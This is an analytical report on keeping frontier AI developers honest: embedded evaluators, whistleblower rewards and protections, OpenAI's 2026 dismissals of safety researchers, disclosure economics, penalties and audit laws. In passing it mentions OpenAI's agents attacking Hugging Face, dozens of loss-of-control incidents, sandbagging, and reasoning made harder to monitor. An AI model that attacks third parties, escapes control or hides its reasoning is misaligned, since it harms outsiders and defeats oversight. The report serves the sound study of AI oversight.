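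The fuller assessment planned for 2027 could still fulfil OpenAI's pledge, so it is too early to say the company has broken it. But OpenAI's own wording, "some of the same" resources, describes less than an employee gets. Outsiders can make this comparison because the evaluators published their terms of access, so companies that promise inside access should let every evaluator publish theirs.

### False reassurance

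An evaluator's presence can make a company look safer than the evidence justifies. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), published three years before Apollo agreed to work inside OpenAI, lists false confidence and "safety washing" among the possible harms of audits. Madoff used the SEC's examinations to reassure investors. An AI company could similarly tell its customers, truthfully, that METR works in its offices, even if METR had found serious problems.

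The small size of the teams adds to this worry. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some of them unread.

Suppose a company produces 1,000 safety documents a week and six evaluators can read 50 each. If they choose at random, they have a 30% chance of reading a particular document. But if signs of a problem appear in ten documents, they have a 97% chance of reading at least one. Krell is therefore right that a small team could miss an incident recorded in a single document, but the same team could still be good at finding a widespread failure. Evaluators can also do better than chance by asking employees where to look.

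Another security specialist quoted in the same article, John Strand, welcomed the arrangement because companies rarely volunteer for this kind of scrutiny. In 2026 the alternative to a small team inside a company was mostly no team inside at all, and two people at OpenAI found real weaknesses in three weeks. The risk of false reassurance is a poor reason to keep evaluators out, though it does justify distrusting a company's summary of an evaluation. Customers can protect themselves by asking for the evaluators' own report and checking which systems it covers and what the company refused to show.

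### Capture and leaks

Evaluators who share an office with the staff they are judging may become reluctant to criticise them, because they come to like the staff, hear their explanations every day and depend on them for help. This risk, called capture, exists even when the evaluator takes no fee, as with METR.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Banking shows that companies with sensitive information can work with outsiders in the building. But unlike METR, bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't replace a strict one with someone more agreeable. Krell adds that large banks get whole teams, that the staff rotate, and that examiners have decades of experience to draw on.

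Rotating evaluators would reduce capture, but evaluators take time to learn how an AI company works, and there are few qualified replacements. Backchecks by a team based elsewhere would let a company keep experienced evaluators. Goyal and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger group of auditors with more independence but less access. Using both makes sense, since the outside auditors can test the released model without relying on the company's goodwill. Transluce also says that embedded assessments can't replace public scrutiny.

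CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and METR now has agreements with two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI. Cooling-off periods, which stop evaluators from moving straight to a competitor, would address part of the problem, and OpenAI's protocols include them. But an evaluator that works with several companies can also tell whether one company's safeguards are unusually weak. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers provided their most capable internal models and information about how they monitored those models. METR sent each developer a private report, and the developers approved which of their secrets could appear in the public one.

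Measures that prevent leaks can also discourage employees from speaking frankly with evaluators. In the summer exercise, OpenAI's employees accompanied the evaluators on site, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, and the evaluators used computers that never left the premises. The computers protected OpenAI's code without hindering the work much. An escort is a bigger problem, because an employee who knows about a hidden failure may not mention it in front of a colleague. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

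## When do insiders expose concealment?

Employees are more likely to expose concealment when the law entitles them to a reward, while protecting their jobs seems to make less difference. Most employees who reveal a fraud under their own name say their careers suffered. Some new laws protect employees of AI companies who report dangers but offer no rewards. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was punishing critics or enforcing its confidentiality rules.

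### Who reveals corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They removed smaller and foreign companies, cases that judges dismissed, and settlements under $3 million, which often mean that a suit had little merit. For each remaining case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first revealed the fraud.

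The companies themselves revealed about 30% of the frauds, mostly after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Of the 152 frauds that someone else exposed, employees exposed 17%, short sellers 14.5%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. Weighting the cases by the size of fines and settlements raised the media's share to 24%.

The 17% figure probably understates what employees contributed. The study credits whoever started the chain of events that exposed a fraud, so it credits The Wall Street Journal for exposing Enron rather than Sherron Watkins, who had warned the chairman. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the study may also have credited the newspaper. But the study covers only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how often employees know about a fraud and keep quiet.

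In the ACFE's 2026 report, 43% of frauds came to light through a tip, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds. These figures come from fraud examiners' largest recent cases, and the association could use fewer than a quarter of the 10,276 responses to its online survey.

In all these cases the employer was the victim, so an employee who reported a colleague was helping the company. An employee who reports that the company hid a bad safety test is accusing their own employer. Such tips are probably rarer, so the 43% is a poor guide to how often employees would expose an AI developer.

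### What an employee can add to a test

A test can show that a company's claim is false, but an employee may be able to show that the company knew. Road tests revealed the gap between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions, but Californian officials learned about the defeat device only when an employee disobeyed instructions and told them.

Employees also know which results a company left out. Former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect". He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. This is one former employee's account, and OpenAI did not comment. But someone reading only the published papers could not have known whether any results had been left out.

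An employee can also tell an auditor where to look. If three of a company's 10,000 test records show a dangerous failure, an auditor who reads 200 at random has a 6% chance of finding at least one. An employee who remembers the name of the project could lead the auditor to all three.

Employees can't report sandbagging that nobody at the company has noticed. They can also be wrong, especially about another team's work, so an overseer should check a tip against records or tests, as the SEC should have done with Harry Markopolos's complaints about Madoff.

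### What speaking costs

Dyck and colleagues examined the 27 cases in which an employee exposed the fraud. In 37% of them the employee stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82%, or about 14 of 17 people, said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed accounting fraud at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again". These people had presumably decided that speaking was worth the risk, so employees who kept quiet may have had even more to lose.

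The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tried to make exposing fraud less risky for employees by strengthening their protection against dismissal. The share of frauds exposed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%. Employees may have been as willing to speak as before, because auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, which necessarily reduced the combined share of everyone else. But the figures give no sign that the protection helped. The researchers suggest that a protected job does little to make up for being shunned at work, and is worthless if the fraud bankrupts the company.

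Much of an AI company employee's wealth may be in the company's equity. Many OpenAI employees received more of their pay in equity than in salary. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms required departing employees to sign a general release within 60 days or lose equity they had already earned. The exit agreement also barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the restriction existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose equity worth about $1.7 million.

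After the news site Vox reported the terms, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's earned equity and would not. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. Altman said he was embarrassed by the equity provision and had not known about it. Even if nobody lost equity, the threat of losing it could still have kept people quiet.

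Employees may also not know whether the law protects them if they give a warning. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. For example, an employee who thinks a legal training method will make a model uncontrollable often can't point to a crime, as someone reporting forged accounts can.

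### What rewards do

Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. In three settled cases in the study by Dyck and colleagues, employees received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, though such cases could take five or ten years. By contrast, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy got only a small consulting contract after approaching a short seller, a lawyer and a newspaper to try to profit from what he knew.

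American health-care companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify for these rewards. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds in the study, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for health care's close regulation and for the number of management layers in each industry's companies. But the percentages imply that employees exposed only about nine health-care frauds, and something else about the industry could explain part of the gap.

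Rewards may encourage false accusations. The researchers found that weak lawsuits, those that judges dismissed or companies settled for under $3 million, made up a smaller share of cases in health care than elsewhere. This evidence is useful but indirect, because the cases were shareholder lawsuits, not employees' reports to the government.

The SEC began a similar programme after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties in cases where these exceed $1 million, so they earn nothing from an accusation that fails. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people. Paying only for successful cases doesn't prevent useless reports, but the main harm they do is to take up staff time, because the SEC still has to prove its case before anyone pays a penalty.

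An employee of an AI developer could use this programme if the developer had misled its investors, but a false safety claim to the public might not qualify. The reward might also be too small. An employee who would lose $3 million in pay and equity by speaking, and who has a 10% chance of receiving 20% of the penalty, would need the penalty to be $150 million to break even on average. A 30% share of Cruise's two fines over its crash report would have been $600,000.

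### Protection for AI employees

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of frontier AI developers even when the conduct they report is legal. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

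The act protects only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who happened to find a hidden test result might not qualify. The act covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. The largest developers also have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported a problem.

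Some evidence suggests that internal reporting channels help. According to the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, frauds at organisations with a formal reporting channel lasted a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months elsewhere. Organisations that set up such channels probably have better controls in general, so the channel may explain only part of the difference. Internal channels are also less useful when the people who receive the reports are hiding the problem.

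In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026, the EU's rules against retaliation have covered people who report such breaches. An employee in San Francisco would probably still have to rely on American law to challenge a dismissal.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees across the United States who report AI security flaws or serious dangers to federal authorities or their own managers. Employees who faced retaliation could seek their jobs back and double their lost pay, and companies could not make them sign these rights away. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties, but Congress had not voted on it by the end of that year.

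### OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals

In September 2026, OpenAI's security staff asked the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Some of them had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three.

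OpenAI said on 1 October that the three fired employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. After they published a letter disputing this, the company said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. In that statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and did not say what the further breach was.

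The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him calling the dismissals "pretextual".

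Wang says OpenAI's only stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, asked the company to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI told reporters that it had no problem with the access itself.

Greenblatt also denies leaking secrets. He was chief scientist at Redwood Research when METR hired him to help analyse the records of the attack. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

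Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI had recently changed its models so that they could think for longer between the reasoning steps they write down, which may make their reasoning harder to monitor. A warning about this change could help outsiders judge a safety claim, but its details could also help a competitor, so the same message might be both a warning and a leak. Anthropic bars METR from seeing its models' architecture, so employees are an especially important source on such changes.

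The differing reasons don't prove that OpenAI invented them, because three employees could each have broken a different rule. Korbak had also written on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. That supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerated criticism, at least until then. But the company has given the public no evidence for its accusation, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. OpenAI's denial is weak evidence because, as Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would have a strong reason to deny it.

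OpenAI has faced a similar dispute before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. The earlier dispute is a reason to examine the company's account closely, but it can't show what happened in 2026.

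A judge or independent investigator could compare OpenAI's investigation file with the researchers' permissions and surviving messages. If the researchers qualified for protection under SB 53, they would have to show that a protected report had contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. The disappearing messages could make the facts harder for both sides to establish. Korbak calls the disappearing-message setting a basic security practice. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal but did not fire the researchers for that alone.

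The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. It had not done so by mid-November, when it announced its agreements with METR and three other organisations. But Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns, so those evaluators could have access to documents but little help from the people who understand them. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules on approved contacts, topics and messaging apps would protect employees who followed them and give OpenAI clearer evidence against anyone who did not.

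## Which laws and penalties make concealment a bad bet?

Concealment is a bad bet for an AI developer when the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what the developer gains by hiding the truth. Few current laws meet that condition for a large company. The European Union can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover, but California's law on the most advanced models caps fines at $1 million per violation. Illinois will be the first American state to require yearly audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

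### Would developers disclose without a law?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers may reveal the truth without being forced to. If buyers can verify claims at no cost, they will read silence as bad news, and every seller except the worst will disclose.

Suppose three developers have models worth 90, 60 and 30 to a customer. Each can prove what its model is worth, but customers know only that there is one model at each value. If all three stay silent, customers will pay the average, 60. The developer of the best model can earn more by proving that its model is worth 90. Customers then know that the silent developers' models are worth 60 and 30, so they will pay only 45 for either. The second developer now gains by proving that its model is worth 60. Customers can then infer that the only developer still silent has the model worth 30.

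This helps explain why developers rush to publish good benchmark scores. But the argument fails if proof is expensive. If proving a model's worth costs 20, the best developer will still do it, because it keeps 70. The second developer would keep only 40, less than the 45 it can get by staying silent, so it stays silent and customers can't tell its model from the worst one. If proof costs 50, nobody discloses. A large developer can easily afford the fee for a limited audit. Delay and the exposure of trade secrets are probably bigger deterrents.

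Customers may also not know whether a silent developer has measured its model. Suppose that three of six developers have never measured their models, which are worth 60 on average, and the other three have found values of 90, 60 and 30. The developers with 90 and 60 disclose. The four undisclosed models are worth an average of (3 × 60 + 30)/4 = 52.5, so the developer with 30 gets 52.5 by staying silent instead of 30 by disclosing.

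A developer can create this uncertainty on purpose by not running a test. If it suspects that its model could help build a weapon, it can skip the experiment and truthfully say that it knows of no such ability. The law has to require tests as well as publication of their results, because a law that requires only publication may encourage developers to skip tests so that they have nothing to publish.

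The argument also assumes that customers care about what the developer is hiding. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which wasn't the customer OpenAI was trying to win. A customer who wants a capable model has little reason to pay more for one whose developer protects third parties better.

### How large the penalty has to be

Let *G* be the gain from concealment, *p* the chance of being caught and *F* the penalty. A company that cares only about money will conceal if

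*G* > *pF*

With a 20% chance of being caught, a gain of 100 needs a penalty above 500 to deter it.

Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million. If the company has a 20% chance of being caught, the expected fine is $120 million, which deters concealment only when the company expects to gain less than that. Better inspections that raised the chance to 50% would raise the expected fine to $300 million. But the fine would not deter a company that expected to gain $2 billion by hiding a flaw, even if it were certain to be caught.

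The American penalties are much smaller. With the same 20% chance of a penalty, California's $1 million maximum deters concealment only if the company would gain less than $200,000 from it. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its reporting and audit rules. If a company concealed something for a year, the maximum would be $365 million, enough to deter concealment worth less than $73 million to the company. Daily penalties suit concealment well because they grow the longer it lasts.

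A company that gets caught may also lose customers, lawsuits or its licence. Cruise paid only $2 million in fines over its crash report, but it also lost its permits in California. These losses add to the penalty, though the company still discounts them by the chance that it won't be caught.

Making a company give up its profits ties the penalty to the gain, but it is not enough to deter concealment. If a company gains 100 by concealing something and has a 20% chance of having to return it, it still keeps 80 on average. The Associated Press reports that California's suit against OpenAI asks for profits to be returned.

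A high penalty can also discourage a company from admitting a false claim that it discovers it has made. If the penalty is 600 and the chance of being caught is 20%, silence costs the company 120 on average. It will admit the error only if the penalty for admitting it is below 120. A regulator therefore needs to punish concealment much more heavily than an error that the company promptly corrects.

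The chance of being caught is the least certain number in all these calculations. Dyck and colleagues estimated that normal scrutiny exposes about a third of corporate fraud. At that rate, penalties would need to be more than three times the gain to deter fraud. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI developers.

### Why inspections should be unpredictable

A company that knows when an inspector will come can behave well that day and conceal problems on other days. Suppose a regulator can afford to examine one in ten of a company's claims. If it announces which one in advance, the company can safely lie about the other nine. If it picks one at random after the company has made all ten, each claim has a 10% chance of being examined, at no extra cost to the regulator. To deter a lie, the penalty then has to be more than ten times what the company would gain from it.

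Companies can predict inspections from a regulator's habits as well as from a timetable. If a regulator inspects only companies with recent scandals, the others learn that they are safe. If it stops inspecting a company after several clean years, the company knows when it can start concealing. Inspectors can visit riskier companies more often, but every company needs to face some chance of a visit. The regulator should raise that chance until companies expect to lose more than they gain by concealing, and no further, because extra inspections would waste effort.

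A company can predict when an annual audit will happen, so the auditor can surprise it only through what they ask to see. The auditor could wait until they arrive to choose which test records to check and which employees to interview. This approach works only if the company can't quickly rewrite the records, which is one reason the strictest proposed audits include tamper-evident logs.

### What current rules allow outsiders to check

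The laws in California, New York and Illinois follow one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must report serious incidents and publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks.

| Rule | Status | Outside checks | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Fines possible since August 2026 | Expected under the voluntary code | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
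| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None required | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Annual audit from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Annual audit, plus ongoing assessment of the largest developers | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order to restrict a model |
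| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | An outside auditor or evaluator | None | None |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. It recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them, as NPR notes. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to use independent evaluators unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce. But the EU's AI Office can test a model itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's own report, and the European Commission can fine a developer for giving it misleading information.

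California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Anyone can compare a developer's published framework with what is known about its conduct, but the law doesn't require an auditor to find out what the developer did.

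SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues report that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger mandatory reporting. Other laws can still apply to OpenAI, and California's suit relies on rules against public nuisances and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times.

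California's two newer laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors will be allowed to carry out audits that companies need to comply with state law, and customers will be able to check an auditor's credentials. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement. They must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so investigators can return to the evidence if a flaw appears later.

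Neither law requires AI developers to get an audit, although an audit can reduce their legal liability. That gives them a reason to volunteer for one, but also to look for a lenient auditor. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside AI companies. California does require audits in one area. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that another new law, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent child-safety audits.

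According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York legislators passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, then dropped it after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. Investigators will still be able to check whether a company met the Act's 72-hour reporting deadline by comparing the date of its report with the date in its logs.

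Illinois will go further by requiring a yearly independent audit of whether a developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions, but the developer may forbid the auditor to copy them or take notes. The audit also covers the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to compare the company's public statements with its records.

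The main gap is that each developer writes the framework it is judged by. If one company promises to test every model for a month and another promises a day, the second can pass its audit with much weaker tests. Under the Senate's version, even the attorney general can ask only for a redacted copy of the report. Its definition of a critical incident matches California's, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not be reportable in Illinois either.

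The FRONTIER Act would close several of these gaps. Its definition of a critical incident includes any loss of control of a model, even if no one gets hurt. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and OpenAI's count of more than 80 such incidents shows how much the term might cover. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022 still has no settled definition of a reportable incident.

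The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the threshold as revenue of more than $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate, while a separate annual audit would check whether the company follows its own framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "adequate" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot to the verifier's judgement.

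The verifier would send its report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, so the company couldn't soften it first. The report would have to describe any important limits on access. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved unsafe, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix. These rules would give verifiers strong incentives to investigate thoroughly, though the company would still choose its own verifier. The bill is weaker than SB 53 on false statements because it covers only false statements that a developer knowingly makes in its published model reports.

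The bill would also override state laws on frontier safety, so California, New York and Illinois could lose theirs. It went to committee in July. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill could reach a vote in December. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals.

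OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. Anyone can check whether a company has appointed an assessor, but the company decides what the assessment covers and can leave the accord without penalty. The promise may still have some legal force, because the FTC has punished companies for breaking published promises about privacy.

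### The case against mandatory audits

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that outside reviews can improve compliance, but that they also cost money, create security risks and can damage a company's reputation. Cost is a weak objection for the companies Illinois covers, because a moderate audit at $1 million would take at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. It would be a much stronger objection if legislators extended the audit duty to small developers.

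The standards for such audits may not be ready. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two laws on auditors because national and international standards were still developing and it feared California would add a separate regime. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few exist for judging whether a frontier model is safe. An auditor may fall back on what is easy to check, such as whether the company has the right documents. The lack of standards is a good reason to start with narrow requirements and revise them often, but a weaker reason to wait, because auditors learn what works partly by doing audits.

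Developers disagree about the rules. OpenAI supported both Californian laws, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company supports required audits. That makes it harder to argue that audits would cripple the industry. But a large developer can afford to comply more easily than a small rival and may prefer one federal law to several state ones, so OpenAI's support doesn't show that the rules are good.

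New York City's law on hiring algorithms provides the best evidence that an audit requirement can become a formality. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose candidates have had to get a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

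The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool largely replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that has decided its tool doesn't count. Nearly all the published audits reported that the tool selected every group at more than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

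In 2024, Lara Groves and colleagues reported similar problems from interviews with 16 people working with the law. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and software companies, and disagreed about who counted as an independent auditor.

Weak enforcement made evasion safer. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city department that enforces the law had received only two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. If all 17 were real, the department caught about 6%, and a fine would have needed to be 17 times the gain from evasion to deter it. The first fine is at most $500, though fines can build up daily.

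The failure of New York City's law is good evidence against audit rules that companies can exempt themselves from and that nobody enforces, but it is weaker evidence against auditing frontier developers. The city has to watch thousands of employers, while the frontier laws cover a handful of companies. A developer also can't easily deny that it earned $500 million. But it still decides whether an incident is serious enough to report, which is much like the choice New York left to employers.
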